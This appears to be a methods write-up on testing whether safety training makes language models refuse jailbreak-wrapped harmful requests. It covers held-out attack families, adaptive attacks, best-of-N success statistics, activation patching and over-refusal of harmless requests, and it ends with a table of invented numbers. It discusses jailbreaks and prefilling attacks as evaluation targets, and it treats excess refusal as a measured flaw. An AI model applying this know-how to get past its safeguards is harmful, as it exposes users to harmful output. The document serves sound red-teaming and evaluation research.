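Good harmless counterparts are hard to write. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote theirs by hand and later found that one was still a harmful request and another was garbled, though removing both pairs changed no result by more than 0.81 percentage points. They chose their layers and settings on about a quarter of the requests, checked them on another quarter and kept the remaining half for the final test, which makes it less likely that their findings depend on settings that happened to suit the requests used to choose them.

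The researcher compares a training run that teaches refusals with three controls, all applied to the same instruction-tuned model. One control run teaches an equally repetitive reply to a harmless group of requests, such as questions about gardening, and another uses ordinary instructions. The third control needs no training and replaces the update to each matrix, ΔW, with a random matrix scaled to the same size. If a measurement gives the same value for the refusal run and the gardening run, it isn't measuring safety. In Altaf's controls, ordinary fine-tuning also concentrated its updates in a few directions, so that pattern isn't specific to safety training. The researcher also needs to repeat each run with the examples in a different order, because the order alone can change which attack works best.

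### What each view predicts

| Measurement | Update responds only to familiar requests | Only the first tokens change | Harm recognised but not refused | Training data has gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-out attack families | Succeed when their activations resemble harmless requests | Succeed if they produce an agreeable opening | Succeed until training links harm to refusal | Succeed until training includes similar attacks |
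| Response ratio | Low for successful attacks | No prediction for the prompt | Low at the start of the answer, while the harm signal at the request stays high | Low for a family until training covers it |
| KL profile after a wrapped request | Low even at the first token | Falls steeply after the first few tokens | No clear prediction | High for covered phrasings, low for others |
| Scaling ΔW | Little gain if the response is near zero | More refusals at the start, few after a harmful opening | Gain only if ΔW carries the harm signal to refusal | Larger gain for covered families |
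| AUROC against outcomes | Response to ΔW predicts refusal | First-token probabilities predict refusal | Refusal signal predicts refusal, harm signal does so poorly | Similarity to training examples predicts refusal |
| Activation patching | Works if it changes the input to ΔW | Works at the start, but not after a harmful opening | Works at the start of the answer, but not at the request | Works, but is unnecessary once training covers the family |

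Attack success on held-out jailbreak families, together with over-refusal, measures generalisation directly. The response ratio, the KL profile and the AUROC are correlational, so they can suggest an explanation, but something else might produce both the reading and the refusal. Scaling the update and patching activations test causes, because the researcher changes the model and observes how its behaviour changes.

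The coverage view and the account of Jain and colleagues predict almost the same results for a single trained model. Distinguishing them requires another training run with more attack families in the data. If attacks outside the added families then also fail, and over-refusal stays low, more data was the remedy. If adding a family protects the model only against that family, the problem lies in how training generalises from the data.

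### Attack families left out of training

For each attack family f, the researcher trains one model with f in the data and one without it, then computes

G_f = (success rate of f when left out) − (success rate of f when included)

If an attack succeeds 40% of the time against the model trained without examples from that attack's family and 5% against the model trained with them, the gap is 35 points. A small gap is evidence of generalisation only if both rates are low. The researcher should also check that the model can interpret the wrapped request, for instance by testing the same prompt on the version from before safety training.

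The attacker must be able to adapt to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences. Attack success against most of these defences was originally reported as near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same thing. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) say that both must use the same definition of a harmful answer, range of requests, attacker resources and constraints, and rule for combining attempts. They compare a mismatch to a medical trial that sets three-year survival under one treatment against two-year survival under another. More data would not fix such a comparison. A judge that makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's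 can also make equal success rates look different.

### What no successes in 100 trials allows

Suppose an attack fails in all 100 trials. If each trial succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which stays above 5% for every p up to

1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

So a true rate of about 3% is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, 20 independent attempts succeed with probability

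1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46

Even if no attack succeeds in 100 trials, an attacker who tries each request 20 times could therefore still get harmful answers to nearly half of the requests. Showing with the same confidence that 20 attempts would succeed on at most 10% of requests requires 569 trials without a successful attack.

The 46% assumes that all requests are equally vulnerable, which is the worst case for a given average. If 3% of requests always worked and the rest never did, 20 attempts would still succeed on only 3%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the cases in between. They assume that the success probabilities of individual requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters b and c and a mean of b/(b + c). The expected success rate after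 N attempts is then

1 − Γ(b + c) Γ(c + N) / [Γ(c) Γ(b + c + N)]

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. With b = 0.3 and c = 9.7, the mean is 3% and the rate after 20 attempts is 29%.

Feng and colleagues fitted this model to 100 attempts per request and predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A fair test should therefore report success at several numbers of attempts. The statistical model applies only to independent attempts, so an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than it predicts.

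### How strongly the update responds

For a matched pair, let a_plain and a_wrapped be the activations that reach a matrix at the last position of the prompt, each scaled to length 1. The response ratio is

‖ΔW a_wrapped‖ / ‖ΔW a_plain‖

In the earlier rank-one example, the components along the update's input direction were 0.9 and 0.1, so the ratio is 0.5/4.5, or about 0.11. Jain and colleagues compared groups of prompts, which can differ in how harmful the requests are. The ratio avoids this by comparing two versions of the same request.

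A high ratio is not enough. A large random matrix stretches almost every input by the same factor. With 4,096 outputs, the lengths typically vary by only about 1%, so a random update would have a ratio very close to 1. To interpret the ratio, the researcher also needs

‖ΔW a_harmless, wrapped‖ / ‖ΔW a_plain‖

where a_plain still comes from the plain harmful request. A generalising update should make the ratio for wrapped harmful requests much higher than the one for wrapped harmless requests. The ratio also ignores direction. The outputs (0, 5) and (5, 0) are equally long, but later layers may use only one of them to refuse. Reporting the cosine between the two outputs guards against this.

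Earlier layers cause a further complication, because they change too. If a₀ is the activation before safety training and a₁ the activation after it, the total change in the matrix's output is

W_ST a₁ − W_IT a₀ = ΔW a₁ + W_IT (a₁ − a₀)

The response ratio measures only the first term on the right. A matrix with a weak update could still pass on a strong refusal signal from an earlier layer, so researchers should measure both terms in every layer.

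### Changes along the answer

For the KL profile, the researcher fixes one harmful answer y and computes, at each token t,

D_t(x) = KL( π(· | x, y₁…y_{t−1}) ‖ π₀(· | x, y₁…y_{t−1}) )

Here π is the model after safety training and π₀ is the same model before it. Measuring D_t on the same answer after both the plain and the wrapped request distinguishes two failures that the original experiments on shallow alignment could not. If D_t is high at the first token after the plain request but low there after the wrapped one, the wrapper has bypassed the update before the answer begins. If D_t starts high after both requests and then falls, the update is shallow.

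KL divergence measures the size of a change but not whether it makes the model safer. If π₀ gives a harmful token and a safe one equal probability, either raising the harmful token to 0.9 or lowering it to 0.1 gives a divergence of about 0.37. The profile should therefore be reported with log π(y_t) − log π₀(y_t), which is negative when training made the harmful token less likely. The ordinary-instruction run is the control, since any training that changes the model's style will also raise the divergence. Even a high divergence and a negative log-probability difference late in the answer don't prove that the model would stop there, so a prefilling test is needed to check that directly.

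### Whether a score predicts actual outcomes

The researcher first records which harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak prompts the model refused and which it answered harmfully. Each request could then be scored by its activation's projection onto the harmfulness or refusal direction, its similarity to the nearest training example, or ‖ΔW a‖. The AUROC measures how well each score ranks refused requests above successful attacks. Comparing AUROCs on the same attacks shows which explanation best predicts failures.

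The outcome audit by Luo and colleagues showed that a score can detect harmful requests well and still rank attacks in the wrong order, so testing it on harmful and harmless prompts isn't enough to validate its ranking of attacks. When the success labels were randomly shuffled, their outcome classifier averaged 0.497 with a spread of 0.072, so a value of 0.6 could easily be chance on a sample with so few successes.

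A score can also reach a high AUROC just by distinguishing between wrappers. Computing the AUROC separately within each wrapper avoids this but needs many more successful jailbreaks, and a nearly perfect update leaves too few to compute it. A second judge is also useful, because each mislabelled answer puts a request in the wrong group.

### Predicting harm from the spectrum of an adapter

Inspecting the weight update would take much less compute than running the model. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) inspected the updates in 38 LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. A LoRA adapter is a small add-on that stores the update to a matrix as a product of two thin matrices, which here limits the update's rank to 8.

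Paul trained ten "healthy" adapters with supervised learning on the preferred answers in a public dataset. He trained fourteen more using DPO with the preferences reversed, eight to favour more harmful answers and six to favour less helpful ones. He made another ten without training, by writing differences between activations into the adapters, and the last four came from a pilot study. A classifier then used each adapter's singular values, and the angles between its main output directions and those of the healthy adapters, to predict how Paul had made it.

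The classifier distinguished the main groups with an AUROC of 1.00, though each test set had only two to five adapters per group. It even separated the two DPO objectives, which the size of the update could not do. Most of the information was in the update's directions.

The link to harmful behaviour is weaker than the title suggests. On HEx-PHI's plain harmful instructions, the healthy adapters complied 11.2% of the time, compared with 26.6% for those trained towards harm and 15.3% for those trained against helpfulness. Across these 24 adapters, the classifier's score for "drift" from the healthy group had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance. But the healthy adapters all scored near 0.001 and the DPO adapters near 0.999, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between the two groups.

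The method doesn't predict harm across training objectives. It flagged the adapters trained against helpfulness, which were barely more harmful than the healthy ones, as strongly as those trained towards harm. Compliance rose steadily with longer training towards harm (rank correlation 0.99) but showed no clear trend with longer training against helpfulness (0.37).

The classifier may also be detecting the training method, because all the healthy adapters came from supervised training and all 14 trained "drifted" ones came from DPO. Adding DPO adapters trained on correctly ordered preferences would test this. When tested across methods, the classifier ranked every adapter made without training as healthier than every DPO adapter (AUROC 0.00). This failure is hard to interpret because the adapters made without training produced broken text. Llama Guard classed 99.4% of this text as unsafe,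 while GPT-4o flagged none of 300 samples as harmful, which shows why judge models should be tested on nonsense text. Paul's tests also included no jailbreak wrappers, so they give no evidence about whether refusal generalises.

### Scaling the update

To test whether the update causes refusals, the researcher runs models with weights

W_IT + αΔW

for values of α from 0 to about 2, and records how often each one refuses wrapped harmful and wrapped harmless requests. The gap between the two refusal rates should widen as α rises. If both rates rise together, the update is making the model refuse the wrapper, or refuse in general.

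The range of α matters because, in the rank-one example, the model refuses the wrapped request only once α reaches 4. A sweep that stopped at 1.5, as Jain and colleagues' did, would have missed this. But real models may stop working properly well before 4, and they would then give no harmful answers simply because they couldn't write coherent ones. Altaf's random updates broke a small model even though they were no larger than its real post-training update.

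Even modest scaling can affect unrelated abilities. When Altaf shrank the whole post-training update of Qwen3-0.6B to about three quarters of its size, the model's score on maths problems rose from 62.3% to 65.8%. So the researcher should test general ability at every α and repeat the sweep with the gardening and ordinary-instruction updates. The researcher should also be careful with numerical precision, because rounding to 16 bits erased 88% of one of Altaf's smaller edits.

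Scaling ΔW everywhere at once shows whether the update as a whole matters, but not which layer or activation does. Patching can narrow this down.

### Copying activations from the plain request

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the plain request and saves some of its activations, then runs it on the wrapped request and substitutes the saved values at the matching places. If the model now refuses, the substituted activations were enough to restore refusal.

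Let L be the score of the likeliest refusal token minus that of the likeliest compliant token. The share of refusal restored is

R = (L_patched − L_wrapped) / (L_plain − L_wrapped)

If L is 4 on the plain request, −2 on the wrapped one and 1 after patching, R is (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)), or 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues use a normalised measure of this kind. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends differences like L over probabilities, which exaggerate effects near a threshold. The researcher should still let the model write a full answer, because a refusal token at the start doesn't guarantee a refusal.

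Copying in the opposite direction, from the wrapped request into the plain one, tests whether the original activations were necessary for refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B on prompts that combined a fictional scenario with a list of tasks and rules. When they replaced the outputs of three attention heads with those from the same prompt without the scenario, the rate of harmful answers fell by 56.2 percentage points. Random groups of heads had no comparable effect. The reverse swap raised the rate by only 20.5 points. For heads that mattered when they added the list instead, the figures were 29.5 and 1.2 points. Restoring a few heads can often bring back refusal, even though disturbing them is often not enough to break it.

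Patching can also succeed for trivial reasons. At the last layer and last position, the activation determines the first token of the answer, so copying it gives R = 1 in any model. Patches in earlier layers are more informative, but they need a control patch from a plain harmless request. Kwon found that harmless activations could restore refusal just as well as harmful ones.

A single random control isn't enough. In Kwon's test of the harm direction, the 24 random directions restored refusal from 0% to 60% of the time, depending on the direction. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that results can also depend on the details of the method, so a finding should hold under more than one version of it.

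A more targeted patch would test the claim that jailbreaks succeed because ΔW barely responds to them. It gives the plain activation to the update alone and leaves the old weights with the wrapped one, so the matrix's output becomes

W_IT a_wrapped + ΔW a_plain

In the rank-one example, this raises the output along the refusal direction from 0.5 to 4.5, well above the threshold of 2. If real models also start to refuse, but still comply when ΔW gets the activation from a plain harmless request, then the weak response was a cause of the jailbreak. If the original patch doesn't make them refuse, the researcher should first try it in several layers at once, because one matrix may contribute too little to change the answer.

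### Two invented updates

The numbers in this table are invented. The generalising update and the narrow one both make the model refuse nearly all plain harmful requests. Before safety training, the model refused 5% of harmless requests placed in jailbreak wrappers. The test uses 200 harmful requests in wrappers that were left out of safety training.

| Measurement | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
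| Success of adaptive attacks | 14% | 11% |
| Refusal of harmless requests in the same wrappers | 7% | 52% |
| Response ratio, wrapped harmful | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Response ratio, wrapped harmless | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| KL after wrapped harmful request, token 1 and token 50 | 2.1 and 0.1 | 2.4 and 0.8 |
| Refusal of wrapped harmful requests, α = 1 and α = 1.5 | 90% and 96% | 93% and 97% |
| Refusal of wrapped harmless requests, α = 1 and α = 1.5 | 7% and 9% | 52% and 71% |
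| AUROC of ‖ΔW a‖, refused against successful attacks | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Refusal restored by patching from plain harmful requests | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Refusal restored by patching from plain harmless requests | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Update B is narrow, although it looks better if only attack success, the first response ratio and the KL profile are reported. The difference in attack success, 22 successes against 28, could easily be chance, and update B refuses half of the harmless requests in the same wrappers. Its response ratios are almost equal for harmful and harmless content, so it is reacting to the wrapper. Scaling it up makes this worse, its response doesn't predict which attacks fail, and patches from harmless requests restore refusal nearly as well as patches from harmful ones.

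Update A comes much closer to generalising. It responds to harmful content inside unfamiliar wrappers, and scaling it up stops more attacks while causing few extra refusals of harmless requests. The patching results suggest that a signal specific to harmful requests is missing in its remaining failures. But its KL divergence is almost zero by the fiftieth token, so its refusals are shallow even though they generalise across wrappers, and it would probably fail against prefilling.
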